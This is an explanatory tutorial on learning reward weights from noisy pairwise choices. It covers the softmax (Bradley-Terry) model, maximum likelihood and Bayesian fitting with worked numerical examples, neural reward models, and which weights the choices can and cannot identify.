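# Learning reward weights from noisy pairwise choices

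## The softmax model of a person choosing between two options

Preference-based reward learning infers what a person values from a series of choices between two options. A statistical program uses these choices to estimate a *reward function*, a formula that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes more. Economists apply the method to commuters choosing between the car and the bus, roboticists to people judging a robot's movements, and AI developers to people comparing the answers of language models. All three fields usually model the person with the softmax rule, under which the person is more likely to choose the better option the larger its advantage.

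Researchers ask people to compare two robot movements partly because picking the better one is easier than scoring or demonstrating a movement. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that people cannot reliably score a robot's movement, and that even experts struggle to demonstrate a good movement on a robot with many joints.

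### From two drives to one number

In the driving task in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the person watches two simulated trajectories of the same car, from the same starting point and with the same other car on the road. Seven features describe each trajectory: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane, and reversing. The driving task in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses four: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading, and distance to the other vehicles. Someone has to choose the features before the first question, and the learner then infers only how much each one counts.

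Write φ(A) for the feature values of option A. Its reward is

r(A) = w·φ(A),

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The numbers in w are the *reward weights*. By convention w has length 1 (the squares of the weights sum to 1), so it records the relative importance of the features and their signs, and nothing else. The sum is a real restriction. A driver who enjoys speed only on an empty road does not fit it, unless someone adds a feature for speed-on-an-empty-road.

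The *feature difference* between options A and B is x = φ(A) − φ(B), and the *reward gap* is w·x, which is positive when A is better. Biyik and colleagues note that x captures all the information in a query, because whatever the two options share cancels out. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a rug or going around it. Both paths end at the goal, so we can learn about the rug from the person's choice, but not about how much the goal matters.

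### The rule

A person who never erred would pick A whenever w·x is above zero. The softmax rule replaces that certainty with a probability:

P(A chosen) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·x)).

β measures the chooser's *consistency*. At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity the probability of choosing the lower-reward option goes to zero. Jeon and colleagues describe β as a coefficient for how rational the human is, and others call it the inverse temperature.

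It often helps to fold the two unknowns into one vector, the *scaled weights* θ = βw, whose direction is w and whose length is β. The rule then has a very plain form. The *log-odds*, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, equal θ·x. Double the feature difference and the log-odds double. (Biyik and colleagues write the rule without any β, so the weight vector in their formula is θ in this notation. They also hold its length to at most 1, which caps β at 1 as well.)

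| Log-odds θ·x | Odds for the first option | First option chosen | Second option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Raising the log-odds of an option from 0 to 1 raises the probability of choosing it by 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 10. β depends on the units of the features, so people with the same β under different lists of features are not necessarily equally careful.

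### Why this curve and not some other

Plenty of S-shaped curves run from 0 to 1. The standard argument for this one starts from noisy perception. Suppose the person never has access to r(A) itself, only to a perceived value u(A) = r(A) + noise, and likewise for B, and picks whichever perceived value is larger. Suppose also that the two noises are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side:

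P(noise ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−βt)).

The standard deviation of this noise is π/(β√6), or about 1.28/β, so a larger β means less noise and more consistent choices. The noise has a nonzero mean, but the mean is the same for both options and cancels when they are compared.

The rest is one integral. Write a = exp(β r(A)) and b = exp(β r(B)).

1. The chance that B's perceived value falls below some level u is exp(−b e^(−βu)). This is the Gumbel formula with t = u − r(B).
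2. The probability density of A's perceived value at u is the derivative of the matching expression for A, which is βa e^(−βu) exp(−a e^(−βu)).
3. A wins if it lands at u while B lands below u. Multiply the two expressions and integrate over every possible u:

P(A chosen) = ∫ βa e^(−βu) exp(−(a+b) e^(−βu)) du.
4. The integrand is the derivative of [a/(a+b)] · exp(−(a+b) e^(−βu)), which increases from 0 to a/(a+b) as u goes from minus infinity to infinity.

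So P(A chosen) = a/(a+b), and dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + exp(−β w·x)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit this derivation to Thompson and Singh in 1967. Course material from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, uses a shortcut. The difference between two independent Gumbel noises of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the softmax curve. With only two options, the noises affect the choice only through their difference, so any other pair with the same logistic difference would give the same choice probabilities.

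Thompson and Singh offered an explanation for why perception might have Gumbel noise. They imagined a sensation as the product of many small stimuli. If the sensation follows the *average* of the stimuli, its noise is close to normal, but if it follows the *strongest* of them, its noise is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. This account is more a hypothesis about the mind than evidence about it. Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for noise of this shape.

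Two other derivations don't use it. Among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, the softmax rule has the maximum entropy (roughly, it builds in the fewest further assumptions). Jeon and colleagues show that a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. Matějka and McKay derive the same formula for a person who gives up a fixed amount of reward for each unit of information they gather by attending to the options. If the options looked alike to this person beforehand, they do best by choosing according to the softmax rule, with β equal to 1 divided by that fixed amount.

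### Where it came from

The idea of noisy perception is older than the softmax formula. In 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Thurstone was trying to build scales for things like the quality of handwriting. He observed that the same person judges the same pair of specimens differently on different occasions. He concluded that a specimen's perceived excellence fluctuates around a most common value, and he assumed the fluctuation was normally distributed. His model has the same structure as the derivation above but a different noise distribution.

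The softmax form appeared a year later, in Ernst Zermelo's work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is named after them. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options should not depend on what other options are available. *Logit* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, traces the link to Gumbel noise to A. A. J. Marley, whose result Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974 and used the model as the basis for an economic method of studying choices such as how people travel.

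McFadden also reinterpreted the noise. According to the committee for the 2000 economics Nobel Prize, which he shared with James Heckman, psychologists had treated individual choice as intrinsically random. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance of what else the person cares about. The algebra is the same, but β describes the chooser on the psychologists' view, while on McFadden's it largely depends on which features the analyst included. Someone who never wavers but cares about smooth braking will look noisy to a learner with no feature for braking. Offering the person the same pair twice would help tell the cases apart, since someone who never wavers gives the same answer both times.

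Roboticists adopted the model to learn from comparisons of trajectories. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, tested their method on simulated driving and then with real users, and Biyik and colleagues cite that paper as a source for the softmax noise model. Deep learning researchers adopted the approach the same year, and it later spread to language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lists the main papers (Christiano and colleagues in 2017, Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, Ouyang and colleagues in 2022) and treats the Bradley-Terry model as the standard abstraction behind this kind of training. In such training, a neural network usually replaces the weighted sum w·φ, but the formula that converts the reward gap into a choice probability is the same.

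### Noise that fades, and slips that don't

Under the softmax rule, mistakes become rare as the difference in reward between the two options grows. The chance of picking the worse option is 1/(1 + exp(β|w·x|)), where β|w·x| is the log-odds of picking the better one. This chance is one half when the options tie, and once the difference is large, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit of log-odds. At log-odds of 10, it is about 1 in 22,000.

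Human error could easily take a form other than softmax. For example, a person might always know which option is better but press the wrong key one time in ten, whether the two drives are nearly equal or one of them ends in a ditch. This person is much more reliable than a softmax chooser on close calls and much less reliable on easy ones. The two agree only where the softmax log-odds in favor of the better drive are about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% chance of choosing it.

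If a person's errors become rarer as the reward gap between two options grows, as the softmax model assumes, a learner can infer the size of the gap from how often the person chooses the better option, so 73% means a smaller advantage than 88%. If the person instead slips at a constant rate, the frequency measures only that rate. The learner could still find out how the person trades one feature against another, but only by searching for the pairs at which the preferred option flips. Inferring strength of preference from a single repeated question therefore depends entirely on the softmax model's assumption about noise. Real people presumably make both kinds of error, and they depart from the softmax rule in other ways too. For instance, Xing argues that they can miss a large difference that is hard to see.

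### A worked example with two features

Suppose options have two features. In the long run, a person chooses one unit of feature 1 over nothing 75% of the time, and one unit of feature 2 over nothing 90% of the time. Adding the same amount of a feature to both options wouldn't change these percentages, because shared features cancel. Estimating the percentages from a limited number of answers is a separate problem.

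Odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1, so the log-odds for feature 1 are ln 3, about 1.10. Odds of 90 to 10 are 9 to 1, so the log-odds for feature 2 are ln 9, about 2.20. Each comparison changes one feature by one unit, so these log-odds are the scaled weights, θ = (ln 3, ln 9). Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, feature 2 has twice the weight of feature 1. Comparing the percentages directly (90 against 75) would wrongly make feature 2 look only a fifth more important.

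θ splits into a consistency of β = √5 × ln 3, about 2.46, and reward weights of w = (0.447, 0.894). Someone with the same w but half the consistency would choose feature 1 over nothing 63% of the time and feature 2 over nothing 75% of the time.

The model also predicts choices the person has not yet been asked to make. When the options are one unit of feature 2 and one unit of feature 1, the feature difference is x = (−1, 1) and the log-odds of choosing feature 2 are ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3, so the person should choose it 75% of the time.

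| First option | Second option | Log-odds | First option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of feature 1 | nothing | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 75% |
| 1 unit of feature 2 | nothing | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 90% |
| 1 unit of feature 2 | 1 unit of feature 1 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 75% |
| 2 units of feature 1 | 1 unit of feature 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 unit of each | nothing | ln 27 ≈ 3.30 | 96% |

The odds in the third row are the odds in the second row divided by the odds in the first, 9/3 = 3. Hamilton and colleagues list this property, the transitivity of odds, among the axioms that lead to the softmax rule. It also means that observed choices can refute the model. If the person took feature 2 over feature 1 nine times in ten, no choice of w and β could fit all three frequencies. A constant slip rate cannot fit even the first two rows, because it cannot produce both 75% and 90%.

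Thurstone's normal noise is much harder to rule out. With equal normal noise on every option, frequencies of 75% and 90% imply that feature 2 has 1.90 times the weight of feature 1, compared with 2 times under softmax. The predicted frequency for the choice between them is then 73% instead of 75%. Even someone who knew the first two frequencies exactly would need about 1,500 answers to the third question before that gap reached twice its standard error. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

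## Estimating the weights from recorded choices

The worked example above started from long-run frequencies, but a learner has only a list of answers, often just one per question. The learner looks for the weights that best account for the whole list. The usual choice is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the value of θ that makes the recorded answers most probable.

### The log-likelihood

Write y = +1 when the person took the first option and y = −1 when they took the second, and write σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for the softmax curve. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a single formula covers both cases: the recorded answer had probability σ(y θ·x). If the answers are independent of one another, the probability of the whole list is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is a sum:

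ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(y θ·x).

This is *logistic regression*, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measurements, with feature differences as the measurements. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Bockenholt with making the connection in 1988. Any logistic regression program can therefore fit the weights, provided the user turns off the intercept, a constant added to the log-odds regardless of x. The intercept must be off because two identical options have x = 0 and must each have probability 1/2 of being chosen. Swapping the order of the options flips the signs of both x and y, so y θ·x doesn't change.

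An intercept would represent a habit of picking whichever option comes first. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) guard against that habit when they collect the data. They have language models play people with different tastes, ask each question with the options in both orders, and keep an answer only if the model picks the same option both times.

### Which way each answer pulls

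The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ σ(−y θ·x) · y x.

The vector y x holds the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is the probability, under the current weights, of the answer the person did *not* give. Each answer therefore shifts θ toward favoring the chosen option, and less probable choices shift it more. The factor is 0.02 for a choice that had a 98% chance and 0.98 for one that had a 2% chance. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the terms for all the answers sum to zero.

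Differentiating once more gives the curvature. With p = σ(θ·x) for the predicted chance of the first option, the matrix of second derivatives is

−Σ p(1−p) x xᵀ.

The second derivative of the log-likelihood at θ in any direction v is −Σ p(1−p)(v·x)², which is never positive. The log-likelihood is therefore concave, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026) note in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that the maximum, if it exists, is unique whenever the feature differences span the whole space. No maximum exists when some weight vector agrees with every answer.

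The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be chosen and 0.018 at log-odds of 4. Comparisons with a nearly certain answer therefore add little curvature to the log-likelihood, which greatly affects how many comparisons a learner needs.

### Fitting by hand

The procedure is short.

1. Compute x for every comparison and record y.
2. Start at θ = 0, where every predicted probability is one half.
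3. Compute p for each comparison, then the gradient g and the curvature matrix J = Σ p(1−p) x xᵀ.
4. Solve J·s = g for the step s and move to θ + s. This is Newton's method. *Gradient ascent* skips J and moves by a small multiple of g.
5. If the log-likelihood went down, halve the step and try again.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the gradient is close to zero. Then β is the length of θ, and w is θ divided by β.

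Take the person from the earlier example, whose true θ is (ln 3, ln 9), or about (1.10, 2.20). Suppose a learner puts each of three questions to them ten times and gets these answers:

| Question | x | First option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of feature 1, or nothing | (1, 0) | 7 of 10 |
| 1 unit of feature 2, or nothing | (0, 1) | 9 of 10 |
| 1 unit of feature 2, or 1 unit of feature 1 | (−1, 1) | 8 of 10 |

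At θ = 0 the expected count for each question is 5, so the three questions overshoot by 2, 4 and 3. The gradient is 2·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) + 3·(−1, 1) = (−1, 7). Every p(1−p) is 0.25, so J has 5 on its diagonal and −2.5 off it. The Newton step solves

5s₁ − 2.5s₂ = −1 and −2.5s₁ + 5s₂ = 7,

which gives s = (0.667, 1.733).

The first entry of the gradient is negative, although the person clearly likes feature 1. This is because the person repeatedly chooses feature 2 over feature 1 in the third question, and at θ = 0 the weight on feature 2 does not yet explain any of these choices. Gradient ascent with a multiplier of 0.1 therefore moves to (−0.10, 0.70), and corrects this only on the next step, once the weight on feature 2 explains part of these choices. Newton's method accounts for the overlap between the questions from the start, through the off-diagonal entries of J.

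For the second step, J has diagonal entries 4.15 and 3.18 and off-diagonal entries of −1.90. The gradient is (−0.17, 1.06), and solving for the step gives (0.156, 0.427). The third step is about an eighth as long.

| Newton steps taken | θ | Log-likelihood | Expected counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −20.79 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 1.733) | −14.60 | 6.6, 8.5, 7.4 |
| 2 | (0.822, 2.160) | −14.37 | 6.9, 9.0, 7.9 |
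| 3 | (0.839, 2.215) | −14.36 | 7.0, 9.0, 8.0 |

A fourth step changes each weight by less than 0.001. The estimate is β = 2.37 and w = (0.35, 0.94), against true values of 2.46 and (0.45, 0.89), so the direction is off by about 6 degrees. After one step, the direction was almost final, but the length had made four fifths of its total change.

### What a ridge penalty does

With only thirty answers, chance can strongly affect the estimate, so a common precaution is to penalize large weights. The learner maximizes ℓ(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This *ridge* penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so there is exactly one finite maximum whatever the answers were.

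On the same thirty answers it has the following effect:

| λ | θ | Length (β) | Direction (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.84, 2.22) | 2.37 | (0.35, 0.94) |
| 1 | (0.41, 1.46) | 1.52 | (0.27, 0.96) |
| 5 | (0.08, 0.73) | 0.74 | (0.11, 0.99) |
| 20 | (−0.01, 0.28) | 0.28 | (−0.04, 1.00) |

The penalty shortens the estimate by design, which makes the person look less consistent than the answers suggest. It also changes the estimate's direction, which is easier to overlook. Near the peak, the penalty multiplies each component of the estimate by roughly j/(j + λ), where j is the curvature along that component, so the components that the data determine least precisely shrink the most. Here the answers determine the difference between the two weights fairly well (j is about 4.8) and their overall level poorly (j is about 1.4). The penalty therefore mostly reduces the level, and feature 1, which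 had the smaller weight to begin with, loses nearly all of its weight. Under a very heavy penalty the estimate approaches g/λ, where g is the gradient at θ = 0, which is why the weight on feature 1 ends up with the wrong sign.

For a fixed λ the distortion fades as answers accumulate, because j grows with their number and λ doesn't. (Programs that average the log-likelihood over n answers instead of summing it need λ/n to give the same estimate.)

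### Keeping a distribution instead of a point

The ridge estimate has a second reading. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, the learner's belief about each scaled weight is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1/√λ. The most probable θ after the answers is then exactly the ridge estimate. A *Bayesian* learner takes the idea further and keeps the entire distribution over weights, starting from a *prior* and multiplying it after each answer by the probability of that answer:

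new belief in θ ∝ σ(y θ·x) × old belief in θ.

Suppose there are only two candidates for the weights, (ln 3, ln 9) and (ln 9, ln 3), and both are equally likely at first. The person then chooses a unit of feature 2 over a unit of feature 1. That answer has a 75% chance under the first candidate and 25% under the second, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first. A second answer of the same kind raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a contrary answer then brings them back to 3 to 1. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final odds.

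With a continuum of candidates, the product of prior and likelihood has no convenient formula, so the learner draws samples from the posterior, often with the *Metropolis algorithm*. From the current θ, the algorithm proposes a random nearby θ′. If θ′ has the higher posterior density, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one, and stays at θ if it doesn't move. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Biyik and colleagues use an adaptive version that also adjusts its proposals based on the samples drawn so far. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* draws 1,000 samples at a time and uses their average, the *posterior mean*, as the estimate.

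The posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, given the prior and the model. It can be short either because the person answered inconsistently or because they answered too few questions, since averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short vector.

Priors differ from field to field. Biyik and colleagues build their cap of 1 on the length of θ into the prior. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses the person's demonstrations of the task to form a distribution over w, then refines it with pairwise choices. Shen and colleagues require weights that are positive and sum to 1, and give consistency its own prior through a temperature τ, which corresponds to 1/β. Their prior for τ has a median of 2. Because they also rescale every feature difference so that its largest entry is 1, a τ of 2 means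 that a person picks the better option only 62% of the time even in the most lopsided comparison. The prior is wide enough for the answers to move τ away from 2. The rescaling is a stranger choice under a softmax model, because it discards how far apart the two options were.

Their experiments are a fair test of whether Bayesian estimation helps. They infer 16 to 29 weights per simulated person and use them to blend specialized language models into a personalized one. With up to 100 answers, the posterior mean varied less across samples of answers than the maximum likelihood estimate did. In simulations where the model and prior were correct, nominal 90% intervals for the scaled weights contained the true values about 89% of the time, even with only 10 answers. Yet the simulated people often preferred the output of the model blended with maximum likelihood weights. Steadier weights did not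 reliably produce better output, perhaps because the blending step adds its own errors.

### The shortcut used in robotics

Several robotics papers replace the softmax likelihood with a simpler function while sampling:

min(1, exp(y θ·x)).

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had already weighted their candidates with a log-concave distribution, one whose logarithm never bends upward. Biyik and colleagues adopt this particular function to speed up sampling, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) likewise says that it makes adaptive Metropolis sampling efficient. The gain presumably comes from the surrogate's simpler shape. Its logarithm is y θ·x when that is negative, and zero otherwise. Log-concavity can't fully explain the gain, because the curvature formula shows that the softmax likelihood is log-concave too.

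| Log-odds of the recorded answer, y θ·x | Softmax likelihood | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1 |

The surrogate exceeds the softmax value by a factor of 1 + exp(−|θ·x|), which is close to 1 for lopsided questions and reaches 2 at a tie. This favors weight vectors that make the question a close call, by up to a factor of two per answer. Lengthening a weight vector, which makes its predictions more confident, also doesn't raise the surrogate for answers the vector agrees with, but lowers it for answers the vector contradicts.

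So the surrogate can't measure consistency, because it reaches its maximum of 1 at θ = 0 for any set of answers. On the thirty answers above, the maximum likelihood estimate has a softmax likelihood about 600 times that of θ = 0, but a surrogate likelihood only about 1/1,800 of that at θ = 0. The surrogate's maximum among vectors of any fixed length doesn't reliably indicate the direction of the weights either, since it occurs at equal weights on the two features, where the third question becomes a tie.

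The posterior mean fares much better than the peak. Averaged over the whole disc of radius 1, the surrogate gives a direction within about 5 degrees of the maximum likelihood direction. Asking the same question ten times is also the worst case for the surrogate, and robot learners normally vary their questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* scores its estimates by the cosine of the angle between the posterior mean and the true weights, which ignores length. The surrogate may well be harmless for that purpose, but the paper's convergence theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem explicitly leaves out the error from approximating the noise model.

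### When a neural network replaces the weighted sum

In a reward model for a language model, a network with parameters ψ assigns each answer a score r(A). Training maximizes the same log-likelihood as before, Σ log σ(y [r(A) − r(B)]). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, gives the negative of this sum as the standard training loss. The scores absorb the scale β, as θ did earlier.

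Write Δ for r(A) − r(B). The gradient for one comparison is σ(−yΔ) · y∇Δ, so surprising choices still pull hardest. The second derivative is now

−p(1−p) ∇Δ ∇Δᵀ + σ(−yΔ) · y∇²Δ.

The first term is the same curvature as before, with ∇Δ in place of x. The second term is zero for a weighted sum, because Δ is then linear in the parameters, but in a network it can have either sign. The log-likelihood can then curve upward, so a local maximum is no longer guaranteed to be the global one.

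Statistical guarantees are also weaker when the reward is nonlinear. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show that the true parameters still maximize the expected log-likelihood in this case. However, their bound on the estimation error contains a term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves and does not shrink as comparisons are added. They left open how to remove it. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, existing theory for logistic regression with deep networks did not directly cover this case, because a reward model has to score both options with the same network.

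In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the *regret*, the true reward lost by picking whatever the estimated reward function ranks highest, instead of trying to recover the parameters. This weaker goal lets them prove a bound that does shrink to zero. For a function of d inputs with smoothness s, and n comparisons, it shrinks like n to the power −s/(3(d + 2s)). With d = 10 and s = 2 the exponent is −1/21, so halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons. When people have clear preferences in nearly all cases, the 3 in the formula falls toward 1 and the factor of two million falls toward 128. Developers train useful reward models on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons with far more than ten inputs, so the bound must be very loose for them. It also assumes that training finds the exact maximum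 of the likelihood, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

A compromise is to freeze most of the network and train only a final weighted sum. Everything in this section then applies again, with thousands of features that nobody chose by hand. Zhu and colleagues note that in a language model these features, φ, usually come from removing the last layer of a pretrained network. *RewardUQ* puts a Gaussian prior on the final weights and approximates the posterior by another Gaussian, whose spread comes from the inverse of the curvature matrix at the posterior's peak. For a full network that matrix is often too large to compute, so researchers commonly train several copies and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty.

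Even for the final layer, *RewardUQ* drops the factor p(1−p) from the curvature to save computation, which makes a nearly certain answer count as much as a toss-up. In the thirty-answer example, the first question contributes 2.4 times as much curvature as the second, but without the factor they would contribute equally. The frozen approach still scored highest in most of the paper's settings, on a measure that combines accuracy with justified confidence. It did well when the frozen network had already been trained as a reward model, but it fell behind methods that also train the network's inner layers when the network was a generic language model.

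## What pairwise choices can and cannot reveal about the weights

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Under the softmax model, a varied enough set of comparisons makes θ identifiable. But θ combines the strength of a person's preferences with how consistently they choose, and no set of comparisons can separate the two.

### Why the scale of the reward is missing

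Set aside for a moment the convention that w has length 1. Take any weights w, any consistency β and any positive number c. Someone with weights cw and consistency β/c chooses the first option with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(β/c)(cw)·x)) = 1/(1 + exp(−β w·x)),

because c cancels. This holds for every x, so (w, β) and (cw, β/c) give any list of answers the same probability, and no list favors one over the other, however long it is.

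Suppose Ana has weights (1, 2) and a consistency of ln 3, about 1.10. Ben has weights (10, 20) and a consistency of (ln 3)/10, about 0.11. Ben cares ten times as much about everything, but his choices respond a tenth as strongly to each unit of reward. Both have the same scaled weights as the person in the earlier example, (ln 3, ln 9), so all three make each choice with the same probabilities, and no number of pairwise questions would tell Ana and Ben apart.

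A Bayesian learner who puts separate priors on the length of w and on β will get an estimate of each, but once θ is known, the priors alone determine the split between them. The proof also assumes that β is the same for every question. If β can vary between questions, the choices leave more than the scale undetermined. Xing shows that reward, attention and default habits can then trade off against one another without changing the choices.

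### Splitting θ by convention

Researchers settle the matter by fixing the size of w or of β. For θ = (ln 3, ln 9), four common conventions give the following results:

| Convention | Weights | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Weights have length 1 | (0.447, 0.894) | 2.46 |
| Weights are positive and sum to 1 | (0.333, 0.667) | 3.30 |
| Feature 1 has weight 1 | (1, 2) | 1.10 |
| Consistency is 1 | (1.10, 2.20) | 1 |

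All the rows give the same probability for any given comparison. The last row is the usual choice for neural reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a noise scale of 1 among the assumptions that lead to the standard Bradley-Terry reward model.

Under the sum-to-1 convention, which Shen and colleagues use, β is the sum of the entries of θ. The convention cannot represent a person who dislikes a feature, so the analyst has to know the direction of each preference in advance and code the features accordingly.

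Fixing both w and β is an assumption about how decisive the person is, not just a convention. Shen and colleagues point out that, because the reward gap in their setup can never exceed 1, fixing the temperature at 1 would keep every choice probability between 27% and 73%, however decisive the person was.

So β values from papers with different reward scales cannot be compared, and converting them takes more than a constant factor. With 16 features, a β of 0.5 under the sum-to-1 convention becomes 0.5 under the length-1 convention if only one feature counts, and 0.125 if all 16 count equally. β also depends on the feature units. If an analyst starts counting feature 2 in half-units, its values double and its scaled weight halves, so θ becomes (1.10, 1.10). Under the length-1 convention, β then falls from 2.46 to 1.55 and the two features look equally important, although the person's preferences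 haven't changed.

Choice probabilities for specific pairs of options can be compared between papers. So can the ratio of two people's consistencies (β), if they have the same reward weights w. A researcher can also measure β on a task whose rewards are already known, but the result depends on the units of those rewards.

### When choices determine θ

The choice probabilities determine θ uniquely if the feature differences in the design span the whole space, meaning that every vector is a linear combination of them.

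The choice probabilities determine the weights θ if and only if the feature differences x in the design span the weight space. Suppose they do, and that θ and θ′ give the same probability for every comparison. The softmax curve is strictly increasing, so the log-odds are also equal, and (θ − θ′)·x = 0 for every x. Since θ − θ′ is a linear combination of these x's, its dot product with itself is also zero, so θ = θ′. If the differences do not span the space, some nonzero vector v satisfies v·x = 0 for every x, and θ + v fits the choices exactly as well as θ.

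With d features, d suitable questions are enough in principle. The learner turns each long-run frequency into log-odds and solves d linear equations, which is how two frequencies gave both weights in the earlier example. From θ the learner can read off the sign of every weight, the ratio of any two weights, and the probability of any choice the person has yet to make. (The exception is a person who always flips a coin. Their θ is zero and has no direction, so w remains unknown.)

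Suppose someone compares hotel rooms, and the larger room is always quieter by a matching amount. Every feature difference is then a multiple of (1, 1), so the answers reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the log-odds for x = (1, 1) are 4, the scaled weights could be (1, 3), (3, 1) or (10, −6). For a choice between a larger room and a quieter one, where x = (1, −1), these weights give log-odds of −2, 2 and 16. A very light ridge penalty would pick (2, 2), the shortest vector that fits, so equal weights that look like a finding would come from the penalty.

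This problem is unavoidable when there are fewer answers than features. The radiology task in Shen and colleagues' experiments has 29 weights that sum to 1, so the weights can vary in 28 independent directions. Ten answers can give direct information about at most ten of these. Beliefs about the other 18 or more can change only through correlations in the prior. The good coverage of Shen and colleagues' intervals after ten answers must therefore have relied heavily on a correct prior.

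Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. If larger rooms are *almost* always quieter, the spanning condition holds and θ is identifiable, but the learner may need very many answers to separate the two weights.

### Constants, reversed tastes and separate items

A constant added to every option's reward cancels when two options are compared, as shared features do. Choices can therefore reveal which of two options is better, but not whether either is good. Someone who picks toast over cabbage may dislike both. Offering "neither" as a third option, or comparing each dish with no dish, supplies a reference point. In the weighted-sum model, a constant is a feature with the same value for every option. Its entry in the feature difference x is always zero, so this is another case in which the observed differences fail to span the feature space.

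The problem is worse for language models, because people normally compare two answers to the *same* prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt at 5 and 3, and two answers to another at 1 and −1. Adding 50 to both scores for the second prompt would not change the predicted probability of any comparison between answers to the same prompt, but it would reverse which prompt seems to have the better answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream behavior, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

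The cancellation in the first proof also works when c is negative. With c = −1, someone with weights w and consistency β chooses exactly like someone with weights −w and consistency −β, who tends to pick whatever they like *less*. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a person who loves speed from a contrarian who hates it. Assuming β is positive rules out the contrarian. This is usually sensible, but the same reversal occurs if a programmer swaps the columns for chosen and rejected options. A few questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the car should stay on the road or drive into a ditch, would expose the mistake.

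Sometimes each item has its own reward, not one computed from shared features, as in chess ratings. The features are then just labels: item 3 has a 1 in position 3 and zeros elsewhere. Each difference x contains one 1 and one −1, so the differences can never span the whole space, and the choices never determine the overall level of the rewards. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, fix the level by making the scores sum to zero. They also note that if the items fall into groups with no comparisons between them, no number of comparisons within the groups can rank an item in one group against an item in another.

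Suppose people compare only A with B and C with D. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 2 for C over D, the scaled rewards of A, B, C and D could be (1, 0, 12, 10) or (1, 0, −8, −10). Enough comparisons of B with C would determine the remaining reward gaps. In general, a chain of comparisons must link every item to every other, which takes at least n − 1 different pairs for n items. The learner can then add the log-odds along the chain to get any reward gap. Features relax this requirement, because what a person reveals about speed in one pair of drives applies to every other pair.

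### When the missing scale matters

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the highest reward. A learner that only has to pick the best option can therefore use θ in place of w.

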